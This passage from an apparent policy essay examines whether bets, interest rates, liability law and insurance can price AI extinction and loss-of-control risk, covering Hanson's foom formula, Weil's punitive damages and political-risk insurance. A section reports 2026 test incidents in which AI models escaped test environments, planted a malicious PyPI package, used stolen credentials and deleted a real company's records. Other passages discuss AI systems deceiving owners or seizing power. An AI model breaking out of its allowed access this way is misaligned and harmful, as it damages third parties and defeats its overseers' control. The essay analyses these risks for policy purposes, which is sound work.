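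The economist Robin Hanson replied that these contracts are loans. The borrower repays two ounces for each ounce received ten years earlier, which is interest of about 7.2% a year. Traders would compare that with the interest on other loans, so the market would mostly reproduce ordinary interest rates. Those rates depend on how much people prefer to have things sooner, as well as on whether they expect to be alive to repay. Yudkowsky later added a note to his post conceding the point.

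Ten years later he made a small bet of this kind anyway. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI not aligned with human aims has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan published the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. The world has not ended if biological humans remain on the Earth's surface, so Caplan wins even if AI takes over and leaves people alive. He would also win if a few thousand people survived a total collapse, although he would have trouble collecting. If Caplan dies before 2030, his heirs can claim the money, but if Yudkowsky dies, his heir owes it only after inheriting more than $200 from him.

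### What the odds imply

Suppose a pessimist receives B now and must repay R in T years if humanity survives. She discounts later money at a real (inflation-adjusted) rate of r a year, leaving aside any risk of extinction. The bet breaks even for her when the chance of extinction is

P = 1 − B × (1 + r)^T / R

For the 2017 bet, B is $100, R is $200 and T is about 13 years. At 3% a year, $200 in 2030 was worth $136 in 2017. The pessimist should take the bet if her estimated chance of having to repay, multiplied by $136, is less than $100. This is true if she puts the chance of survival below 73%, or the chance of extinction above 27%.

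| Real interest rate | Break-even chance of extinction by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

The bet does not show that Yudkowsky thought the chance of extinction was above 27%. If a bank would have lent him $100 at 3%, that loan would have been better for him however likely he thought extinction was. He would have owed $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and nothing under either arrangement if the world ended. He also seems to have had another motive, since the terms required Caplan to mention that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets.

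We can infer even less from Caplan's side of the bet. A bond paying 3% above inflation would have turned his $100 into $147 by 2030, while the bet gives him $200. Both would be worthless after extinction, so if he was going to save the $100 anyway, the bet was better for him even if he thought extinction was 90% likely. Caplan described it as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

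In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet on the same terms. He paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. Colburn will owe double what he received in less than four years, so he is borrowing at more than 19% a year above inflation. With a discount rate of 3%, he would need to think the chance of extinction was above about 44% for the bet to be worth taking.

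Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, which he thinks they would do if they took their own view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone nearly certain of doom, but a much weaker one to someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction in the next ten years. That belief is a reason to discount the future by about one extra percentage point a year, which would not make a loan at 5% above inflation attractive to most people. Pessimists may also want to save their money for preventing the disaster.

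### Borrowers who might not repay

A person who expects the world to end has little reason to save money for debts due after the predicted date. If the world survives, an optimist who lent to them may find that they have spent everything and have nothing a court could seize.

Suppose a lender is certain that humanity will survive, wants a 3% return and sees a 20% chance that the borrower will default. For $100 now, the lender will ask for about $184 in 13 years. An observer who put these sums into the formula would get a 20% chance of extinction, although the lender was allowing only for default. If the lender also saw a 10% chance of extinction and wanted compensation for it, the formula would give 28%, and the contract wouldn't show how much of that came from each risk.

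The borrower's age matters too. A childless man of 85 might be willing to take a loan due in 13 years because he expects to die before then, whether or not humanity survives.

The optimist could ask for security, but locking $200 in an account would have left Yudkowsky with less to spend before 2030 than if he had never bet. A house is better security because the borrower can live in it until the loan is due. But a pessimist who owns a house can already get a mortgage from a bank, probably at a lower rate than Caplan's.

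### Interest rates as a forecast

Bets between individuals are tiny, but people lend governments trillions of dollars, sometimes for 30 years or more. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that interest rates on these loans should reveal whether investors expect AI to either transform the world or destroy it. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. People who expect to be much richer soon also have less reason to save, so an expected boom would push rates up too.

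The argument rests on a standard equation for the real interest rate, with a term added for extinction:

r = ρ + δ + ηg

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ is impatience, or how much people prefer to have things sooner.
- δ is the yearly chance of extinction.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.
- η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

Suppose impatience is 1%, growth is 2%, η is 1 and there is no risk of extinction. The interest rate is then 3%, so someone who lends $100 for a year gets back $103. If there is a 2% chance that everyone dies before repayment, the lender must be promised about $105 for the expected repayment to stay at $103. Borrowers will agree to this because there is a 2% chance they won't have to repay. The interest rate rises from 3% to about 5%.

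A 2% yearly risk of extinction adds up to a 45% chance over 30 years. By raising the interest rate from 3% to 5%, it also lowers the price of a bond that pays $1 in 30 years from 41 cents to 23 cents. Faster growth could have the same effect, since the interest rate would also be 5% with no extinction risk if AI raised growth to 4%.

This method could detect very large risks. If lenders believed the estimate, attributed to Marcus Williams, of a 70% chance of extinction within three years, they would demand about 54% a year on a three-year loan, and they don't. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would add only a little over one percentage point to ten-year rates. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% by 2100 would add about 0.005 points, which is too little to detect.

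In an online post, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

This mistake could persist in markets more easily for extinction than for growth. An investor who correctly expects a boom can bet on it and enjoy the profits afterward, but one who correctly expects extinction and bets that bond prices will fall benefits only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the money.

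The equation may also be wrong about how frightened people behave. Someone who fears a terrible disaster but hopes to survive it may save more, which pushes interest rates down. If AI made both extinction and survivable disasters more likely, their effects on interest rates could partly cancel out.

### Bond yields around AI releases

If investors take transformative AI seriously, news about AI should move bond prices. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* using yields on US government bonds, the interest a buyer earns at the current price. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

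Yields fell around these releases, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that movements as extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side of a release. For a 30-day window, the figure was 13%, which is much less convincing.

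They then divided the releases by whether users of the forecasting site Metaculus had moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. Movements this extreme would occur by chance less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one. Yields did not clearly change around the other 13 releases. So the bond market does seem to react to AI news, but the simple argument predicts that yields would rise if faster AI progress means more growth or more danger.

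Taken at face value, the equation implies that investors became less worried about extinction or expected slower growth. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that an average release would have to lower expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lower investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Extreme outcomes here include both extinction and abundance so great that money no longer matters. If all 30 releases had lowered the estimate by that much, the total reduction would be nearly three percentage points. That is possible only if investors started with a very high estimate or other news kept raising it between releases.

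One of their tests compares the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected Treasury bonds. Ordinary bonds repay a fixed number of dollars, while inflation-protected bonds repay more if prices rise. Both are worthless if nobody is alive. If investors changed only their estimate of the probability of extinction, the prices of an ordinary bond and an inflation-protected bond due on the same day would change by the same percentage. But for longer-term bonds, the two prices changed by different percentages, which suggests that investors also revised their expectations about futures in which people survive.

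Several economists have offered explanations in which yields fall even though investors expect AI to speed up growth:

- AI may mainly enrich people who own shares, while the households whose saving determines bond yields expect to have less. An abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero.
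- AI may enrich people who save a large share of their income, and they may put much of it into safe bonds.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, dispute the reading that investors have lowered their growth forecasts, and Andrews and Farboodi list their work among the explanations based on government debt.

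In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, interest rates rise rather than fall. If people expect their share of future AI labour to depend on their wealth when the technology arrives, rates rise substantially beforehand. Maresca's two models can therefore explain either a rise or a fall.

According to Andrews and Farboodi, a follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. The study also notes that, in theory, the prospect of either complete abundance or extinction would raise long-term rates. The rise around open models could therefore mean that investors expected more growth from them or considered them more dangerous.

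### Why real rates are high in 2026

Long-term real interest rates are no longer low. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US bonds averaged 2.58% in December 2025 and 2.66% in April 2026 (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026). By August it was around 3%, close to its highest in 18 years (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). The yield on ten-year inflation-protected bonds was 2.95% on 3 December (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

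AI may have contributed to the rise even if nobody feared extinction. Robertson reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, more than double their total for all of 2025. Investors demanded higher returns to keep buying them. The US government was also borrowing about $1.9 trillion a year. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) also says that data-centre investment pushes rates up, but finds that lower housing investment is offsetting this for now.

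Others give more weight to growth in explaining the rise in bond yields. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thinks investors may be expecting an AI productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive* (Phillips, 2026) found that, by one measure, hopes of stronger growth were the main cause.

Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government debt instead. When AI shares fell sharply in early November, two-year and ten-year yields fell too, but the market-implied yield on a ten-year loan starting in ten years did not. Brooks argues that it would have fallen if AI had been holding it up. This is useful evidence about the boom in data centres, but it covers only one week, and a fall in share prices need not change anyone's view of extinction risk.

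None of these explanations requires investors to expect to die, and the interest rate alone cannot show whether they do. A real rate of 3% fits the earlier example, which has no risk of extinction, but it also fits impatience of 0.5%, growth of 1% and a 1.5% yearly chance of extinction.

### What a probability leaves out

Even if economists could remove every other influence, they could infer only the probability of a disaster from interest rates. Rates depend on whether people would rather consume now or later, so a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that killed only lenders and borrowers would raise them by about as much as a 1% yearly chance of one that killed everyone and prevented all future generations. A regulator could use the probability to set a fee like the one Trout proposed, but would still have to decide how much the lives were worth.

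Higher interest rates also affect borrowers in general, not just whoever creates the danger. Suppose an AI developer adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of extinction, and rates rise by the same amount. If the developer has $10 billion of variable-rate debt, it would pay an extra $100 million a year, but so would a supermarket chain with the same debt. A family with a $400,000 variable-rate mortgage would pay an extra $4,000 a year. If the developer removed the danger, most of the savings would go to other borrowers.

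Bets between individuals don't charge the developer anything. Caplan pays Yudkowsky and Colburn, and he isn't building the AI that they fear.

### Tickets to a refuge

In 2008 Hanson suggested a market where people would trade tickets that give the holder a place in a refuge, such as a well-stocked bunker. A ticket could be extremely valuable in a disaster that made money worthless, so people would have reason to pay more for it as the danger grew.

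Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance this year of a pandemic that kills everyone outside the refuge, and people inside have a 50% chance of surviving. The ticket reduces its holder's risk of death by one in 20,000. At $10 million per statistical life, it is worth about $500 for the year. If the chance of the pandemic doubles, the ticket is worth $1,000.

The price of a refuge ticket would be hard to interpret, because it would also depend on how many places were for sale and whether buyers thought they could reach the refuge in time. Buyers would also have to trust the guards to let them in, since no court could enforce the ticket. The seller might have nothing to do with causing the danger.

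Like a Mars settler's insurance against the loss of Earth, the ticket loses value as survival becomes less likely. If people in the refuge had only a 10% chance of surviving the pandemic, the ticket would be worth $100 instead of $500.

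## Charging extra for near misses

Nobody can sue over extinction, but people can sue over smaller accidents. If an accident could easily have become a catastrophe, a court could make the company responsible pay for the risk of catastrophe as well as for the damage. The law could also require companies to insure against this larger liability, so they would pay for it through their premiums before any accident.

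Charging extra for near misses is the most promising way to bring extinction risk into a premium, because the claimant, the court and the insurer would all still exist when the payment was due. Criminal law works similarly. As Weil pointed out to Filan, someone who tries to commit murder and fails gets a longer sentence than someone who only meant to beat the victim up.

### Hanson's formula

Robin Hanson, the economist who suggested refuge tickets, has a simple formula for such damages. *Foom Liability* (Hanson, 2023) discusses "foom", slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it, after which it might kill everyone. Hanson worried less about this than some people do, but he noted that a lot has to go wrong before foom ends in extinction, so there should be many more cases in which an AI system tries to hide its plans or resist its owners and fails.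 If owners had to pay heavily for those failed attempts, they would have a reason to prevent extinction too.

Under his formula, the damages are

D = (M + H) × F^N

- D is what the AI system's owner owes.
- H is the harm to the victims.
- M is a fixed sum, greater than zero, that the court adds to the harm.
- F is a multiplier greater than 1.
- N is how many of eight conditions helped to cause the harm.

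The eight conditions are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, handled a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, was negligently monitored by its owner, had values that had changed greatly, fought its owner for control of itself, and stole other people's property.

Suppose an accident does $100 million of harm and involves five of these conditions. If M is $10 million and F is 2, the owner owes $110 million × 32, or $3.52 billion. With none of the conditions, the owner would owe $110 million, and with all eight, about $28 billion.

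M matters most when a dangerous system does little damage. If a system meets all eight conditions but its owner shuts it down after only $10,000 of harm, the damages are about $2.56 billion. Without M they would be $2.56 million, which a large company would hardly notice.

Hanson would make owners strictly liable, as the law already does for people who use dynamite or keep pet tigers, because it is hard to judge how much care is enough. He would also require them to carry insurance where damages could exceed their wealth. Yudkowsky, who is far more worried about foom than Hanson is, said he could see the scheme "actually helping" if it were enforced worldwide.

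The formula means courts don't have to estimate the chance of extinction, and Hanson wanted to limit how much judges and juries could decide for themselves. But Weil told Filan that the formula seemed fairly arbitrary. It gives every condition equal weight, and many of the conditions are matters of degree. If a system wrote a little of the code for its successor, lawyers could dispute whether it was improving itself. In the $3.52 billion case, a sixth condition would double the damages to $7.04 billion.

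### Weil's punitive damages

Weil wants courts to estimate the danger directly and charge for it through punitive damages, the money a court awards on top of compensation. These damages would equal the expected harm from catastrophes over which nobody could sue or collect.

He gave Filan the example of an accident that could have been far worse. The chance that it would kill a million people was one in 10,000, and the chance of extinction was one in a million. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is:

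- 1/10,000 × 1 million deaths × $10 million = $1 billion
- 1/1,000,000 × 8 billion deaths × $10 million = $80 billion

The total is $81 billion. A developer with a 50% chance of making $100 billion from the same system has an expected gain of $50 billion. If it did not have to pay for the danger, it would probably go ahead, even though the gamble would be a net loss for the world as a whole.

A court can charge the developer only if a near miss happens and somebody sues, so the award must exceed $81 billion for the developer's expected payment to equal that amount. If the chance of a near miss is 50%, the award must be $162 billion, which is more than the $131 billion Anthropic has on hand. If the chance is 1%, the award must be $8.1 trillion, which nobody could pay.

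Weil also has a formula for dividing the punitive damages among the victims, which he explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. Each plaintiff receives

S = U × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- U is the total expected harm that courts could never make good. Weil calls it N, but it has nothing to do with Hanson's N.
- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation.
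- CT is the total expected harm for which courts could order compensation.
- EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If halving the one would halve the other, EP is 1.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the injuries that courts could compensate.

The last fraction gives more money to victims of the accidents most closely related to catastrophe. Suppose U is $2 billion and a system does equal harm to two groups, people it deceived and people who relied on its faulty arithmetic. If EP is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the arithmetic, the deceived group receives about $1.67 billion and the other about $330 million. The developer therefore gains five times as much by preventing the deception.

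*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives a longer example. An AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 people. A jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion of harm, or an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 victims, that gives each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

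This award is too small unless the accident was certain to happen. If its chance was 50%, the developer could expect to pay only $1 billion for creating $2 billion of expected harm. Weil's formula corrects for this if CT is the harm that the developer should have expected beforehand. A 50% chance of $10 million in harm makes CT $5 million, so the punitive damages double to $4 billion. But Weil also suggests that courts could work out CT from the harm the system actually did, which would be easier but would bring the award back to $2 billion.

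### Whether courts could award the money

When Trout proposed his government fee in 2024, he made four criticisms of Weil's plan:

- It would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might be unconstitutional.
- Accidents that are correlated with uninsurable risks might be hard to find.
- Courts would estimate the correlations inconsistently and without using all the available information.
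- The damages would give developers such an indirect and noisy signal that they might prefer to invest in lawyers.

The legal obstacles are serious. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also makes courts reluctant to allow punitive damages that are many times the compensation, and in the clinical trial they are 200 times as large. If a court allowed only nine times the compensation, the victims would share $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5% of the expected catastrophic harm.

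Weil replies that some precedents support high multiples, and that state courts can drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. Punitive damages exist partly because ordinary compensation sometimes deters too little, even when nobody was malicious. But he told Filan that he doesn't expect courts to agree. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes paying, and courts did not adopt the idea.

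Legislation is more promising, partly because a statute would warn companies in advance, which might satisfy some of the courts' concerns about due process. However, legislatures that change liability law nearly always make it harder to sue. AI might be an exception. *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a congressional committee in September that AI companies should be "liable for what they build and generate". But he was opposing exemptions from liability, which is a much weaker position than supporting punitive damages for harm that did not happen.

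A statute would also need to change the rules on compensation for deaths, which in almost every state leave out the value of life to the person who died. Weil points out that under these rules the compensation for a quick and painless extinction would be zero, so punitive damages based on it would be zero too. He doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would apply the rules so literally, but he would still change them to count the value of a life to the person living it.

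### Whether insurers could cover it

Some American states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages, on the theory that a punishment should fall on the wrongdoer. In those states, a developer's premium would not include the extra damages. The developer would have to pay them itself, but only up to the value of its assets.

A legislature could make an exception, and would have good reason to, because Weil's damages are meant to make developers take the right amount of care, and an annual premium can do that as well as a punishment can. But insurers might not want to sell this coverage. Trout and colleagues note that limiting or banning punitive damages is one way to make liability easier to insure, while Weil, who contributed to their plan, wants to expand those damages.

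Insurers are already withdrawing from ordinary AI risks. CSIS cites an April 2026 report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. If the law required AI developers to have insurance that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban their work. Weil accepts this up to a point. Under his plan, a developer could not release its system if it could neither find affordable cover nor raise enough capital to insure itself.

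Compulsory insurance appeals to him in large part because a developer that dismisses the danger would have to convince a more cautious insurer. But the insurer would be cautious about its own payments, so it would have no reason to refuse a system that was likely to cause extinction but unlikely to cause a near miss.

### Catastrophes without warnings

Punitive damages work only if developers expect near misses to be much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, the damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. He thinks ten near misses per catastrophe would probably be too few to deter the most extreme risks.

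If the largest insurable loss is $10 billion, it would take 1,000 near misses per catastrophe to account for a harm of $10 trillion, or a million deaths at $10 million each. At the same value per life, extinction is a harm of $80 quadrillion, so near misses would have to be eight million times as common as extinction. Even with policies of $1 trillion, they would have to be 80,000 times as common.

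An AI system that behaved well until it could kill everyone might cause no near misses. Weil replies that developers cannot be sure whether they have built such a system, and that a slightly different one might reveal itself before it could succeed. Some systems might also pursue short-term goals without trying to avoid detection. He sees no strong reason to think that near misses will be rare, but admits that the plan would work badly if they were. In that case, he would consider requiring government approval before systems are released, as with drugs.

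Even if near misses are common, developers might learn to prevent them without making extinction less likely. Weil's formula is supposed to remove the benefit of doing this. If a developer reduces the chance of a near miss from 50% to 5% but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, the award in his example rises from $162 billion to $1.62 trillion, so the expected payment stays at $81 billion.

This works only if the victims can collect the whole award. If they could collect at most $100 billion, the developer's expected payment would fall from $50 billion to $5 billion, even though extinction would be just as likely. If the developer could prevent near misses entirely, it would pay nothing, as Weil acknowledges. With a limit on what victims can collect, it would also expect to pay less if it prevented only some of them.

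A company could save even more by hiding its near misses. Trout and colleagues warn that fear of liability can lead companies to hide the findings of their own investigations, and they report evidence that this already happens with cyber insurance. They recommend laws that require disclosure. Weil's plan would need such laws, because a company that expected to owe billions for a near miss would have a strong incentive not to look for one.

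### What a jury would have to estimate

Weil suggests that technical experts could list the ways a system might cause a catastrophe and then estimate, for each, the probability that the system is capable of it and the probability that a capable system would do it. If both are one in 1,000, the chance is one in a million, and the expected harm from extinction is $80 billion. If both estimates are ten times too low, the true figure is $8 trillion.

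The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the developer trained or released the system. It should not simply ask how close the accident came to killing everyone. The system may no longer pose much risk by the time of the trial, because it has already failed in a limited way and the developer has probably withdrawn it.

Trout is plainly right that such estimates would vary widely. Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. He adds that every policy for reducing the risk depends on some estimate of it, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers ordinary regulation, but a weaker one to Trout, whose fee would draw on a regular survey of many experts and be known to developers in advance.

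It is also hard to know whether juries' estimates are right on average. Builders' bills will show if juries overestimate the cost of repairing a roof, but no such record would show whether a jury that put the chance of extinction at one in a million should have put it at one in a billion.

Large awards would make good lawyers very valuable. If a better legal team reduced the chance of losing a $162 billion case by ten percentage points, it would save the developer $16.2 billion on average. Insurance might not do much to reduce this incentive, because insurers also sometimes find lawyers more attractive than safety engineers, as Trout and colleagues note.

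Developers might also move to countries with weaker laws. They would still be liable if they harmed people in the United States, but victims could have trouble collecting from a company with no assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, though he admits one between the United States and China may not be feasible.

### The 2026 test incidents

In 2026 AI models from several companies broke into other companies' computer systems during tests of their hacking abilities. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports that two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and reached the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports that Meta admitted to a similar incident. Uren adds that Google's Gemini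 hacked three companies in May.

Anthropic has described four incidents involving its Claude models. Each model was supposed to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave it access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used stolen credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. According to TechSpot, it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

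Courts can order compensation for much of this harm. The victims could claim the cost of investigating the break-ins, removing the malicious package, restoring records and warning users, as well as any lost business. They might also be able to sue more than one company. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the same contractor was behind the tests at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and that important questions about legal liability remained unanswered. In most American states, if several companies are liable for the same injury, the victim can collect the full compensation from any of them.

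Suppose the Mythos 5 incident did $5 million of harm. To use Hanson's formula, a court would have to decide how many of his conditions helped to cause it. The model acted as an agent and could do a wide range of tasks, and a court would probably count the credentials as stolen property. With those three conditions and the same M and F as before, the damages would be $120 million. The court might add negligent monitoring because of the faulty setup. It might also add deception because the model distributed a malicious package, although Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence from the company. With all five conditions, the damages would be $480 million.

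Weil's plan would require much more guesswork. A lawyer for Anthropic could point out that each incident involved a single copy of a model that was only trying to finish its task, and that some of the models tried to stop. The tests also lacked the safeguards in Anthropic's public products. A lawyer for the victims could reply that Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers reran the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

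This is useful evidence about recklessness, but it is of little help in estimating the chance of extinction. An expert estimate of one in a billion would support punitive damages of $80 million, and an estimate of one in a million would support $80 billion, before any increase to allow for near misses that never happen. Although Anthropic uses the word "reckless" for the behaviour of its models, the victims would probably also have to show that the company itself had been reckless.

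The incidents also show how a developer could avoid the damages without reducing the danger much. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. That precaution is cheap and clearly worth taking, but the model would be just as willing to do harm if it got internet access some other way, and there would be no victims to sue.

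### What the premium would reflect

If the law adopted Hanson's formula and an AI developer had a 1% yearly chance of causing the $3.52 billion accident, its fair premium would be $35.2 million. Without the formula, the premium would be $1 million, to cover the $100 million of harm. A safeguard that prevented deception would reduce the number of conditions from five to four and save the developer $17.6 million a year. But a safeguard that stopped terrorists from using the system to design a deadly virus might save much less, because that misuse might involve only one or two of Hanson's conditions.

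Under Weil's plan, the premium could rise with the chance of extinction itself. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing a near miss, courts estimate the catastrophic risk perfectly, and the developer's policy pays at most $10 billion. The fair premiums, excluding ordinary compensation and the insurer's margin, are as follows.

| Chance of extinction | Expected harm | Award after a near miss | Fair premium |
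|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $80 million | $800 million | $80 million |
| 1 in 100 million | $800 million | $8 billion | $800 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | $800 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $80 trillion | $800 trillion | $1 billion |

Unlike an ordinary premium, this one falls when a developer reduces a very small risk of extinction. A developer that reduced the chance from one in 100 million to one in a billion would save $720 million. But if the chance is above one in 80 million, the award exceeds the policy limit and the premium stops rising. A developer that reduced the chance from one in 1,000 to one in a million would therefore save nothing on its insurance, although it would have prevented far more expected harm.

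Even below the limit, the insurer would cover the developer's liability for near misses, so it would need to predict how often these happen and how much courts would award. If the true chance of extinction was one in 100 million but courts consistently accepted one in a billion, the fair premium would be $80 million instead of $800 million. An insurer that knew the true chance and charged for it would lose its customers to insurers that charged for what courts were likely to award.

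## How the argument changes when people survive but lose control

If people survive a loss of control, billions of them could have something to claim for. Unlike the survivors of a total collapse, they might also still have courts, banks and money. Whether insurance could help them depends on four questions:

- Is there a claimant?
- Is there a court independent enough to rule against whoever now holds power?
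- Is there a payer who is both able and willing to pay?
- Can a policy define the loss, and can money repair it?

The answers depend on how people lose control.

| Case | Claimant | Independent court | Able and willing payer | Loss that money can repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize power worldwide and leave people alive | Yes | No | Only if the AI systems allow it | Partly |
| A small group uses AI to seize power worldwide | Yes | No | Only if the group allows it | Partly |
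| People lose influence gradually while courts still work | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes, for lost income | Lost income only |
| Machines take most jobs but property rights hold | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone sets assets aside | Mostly |

### How insurers cover seizures by governments

Political-risk insurance protects companies against governments that confiscate their property, cancel their licences or stop them taking money out of the country. According to Clifford Chance's *A Guide to Political Risk Insurance* (2025), the sellers include private insurers, syndicates at Lloyd's of London, and state-backed bodies such as MIGA, part of the World Bank.

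Suppose a company owns a $100 million power station abroad, and there is a 1% chance each year that the local government will seize it. The fair annual premium is $1 million. After a seizure, the insurer pays the company and takes over its right to pursue the government. MIGA's *Expropriation* sets the payment for a total loss at net book value, roughly the investment's value in the company's accounts.

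Governments often take property without saying so. A government might raise a power station's taxes, then cut the price it pays for the station's electricity, then refuse visas to the engineers. Insurers call this "creeping" expropriation, and MIGA covers it. But it is hard to distinguish from ordinary government policy. OPIC, an American agency that used to sell similar insurance, excluded losses from lawful regulation and taxation. Clifford Chance warns that insurers and policyholders often dispute whether a covered event caused the loss.

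Political-risk insurance works because the insurer and the arbitrators are outside the country whose government took the property. The insurer's money may be in London or Washington, and private arbitrators usually settle disputes over the policy. That government can't dismiss the arbitrators or empty the insurer's accounts.

The insurance can even cover an investor when the government interferes with a tribunal. Under MIGA's Breach of Contract cover, the investor first goes to arbitration or uses whatever other dispute procedure the contract specifies. If the government obstructs the case, or loses and doesn't pay, MIGA pays the investor, up to the policy limit.

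The American power company CalEnergy had cover of this kind for two geothermal projects in Indonesia. After the government suspended the projects, CalEnergy's subsidiaries took Indonesia to arbitration, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Risky Business* (2017). CalEnergy's policies covered expropriation and, separately, arbitration awards. The separate cover mattered because a government can break a contract without expropriating the investment. Expropriation traditionally meant a breach of international law that deprived an investor of most of an investment's benefits, according to projectfinance.law's *Lessons From Foreign Investment Disputes*.

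If a small group used AI to seize power in one country, political risk insurance could still pay. MIGA's *War and Civil Disturbances* cover includes damage from coups and revolutions, so a foreign company whose factory burned down in the fighting could collect from an insurer outside the country. But MIGA insures at most $250 million per project on its own, usually for up to 15 years. Its purpose is to encourage foreign investment in developing countries, so citizens who lost their homes and their right to vote in the coup would have no such policy.

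### A worldwide seizure of power

If someone seized power over the whole world, no insurer or arbitrator would be outside the new rulers' reach. Plenty of wealth could remain, since the rulers would have little reason to destroy farms and factories they could use. But an insurer could pay claims for the seizure only if the rulers allowed it. Trout and colleagues write that only the state can insure some risks, but here the state could not step in, because it would belong to the people or machines that had caused the loss.

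Ordinary insurance might continue. The rulers might let drivers insure their cars and judges decide who caused a crash. But the courts would still lack the independence that matters here, because those judges could not order the rulers to give up power or pay for having taken it.

A government that confiscates a power station today often has some reason to settle, because it wants foreign loans and investment. It also depends on its own people. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, as the summary of *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a few people could use AI to seize power, notes. According to the summary, leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and one could succeed even in an established democracy. A group with AI soldiers and officials, and no foreign rivals, would have much less reason to honour anyone's claim.

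It makes little difference to an insurer whether the new rulers are people or AI systems, because either would be allowing payment as a favour. People might let some claims through to be popular, and AI systems might do so because paying them would cost almost nothing.

An insurer could still calculate a fair premium by guessing how likely the new rulers would be to let it pay claims. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a worldwide seizure of power this year, and a policy promises $1 million if it happens. If there is a 10% chance that the rulers would let the insurer pay, the fair premium is $5,000. If the likely rulers become more ruthless and that chance falls to 1%, the fair premium falls to $500, even though the future being insured against has become worse.

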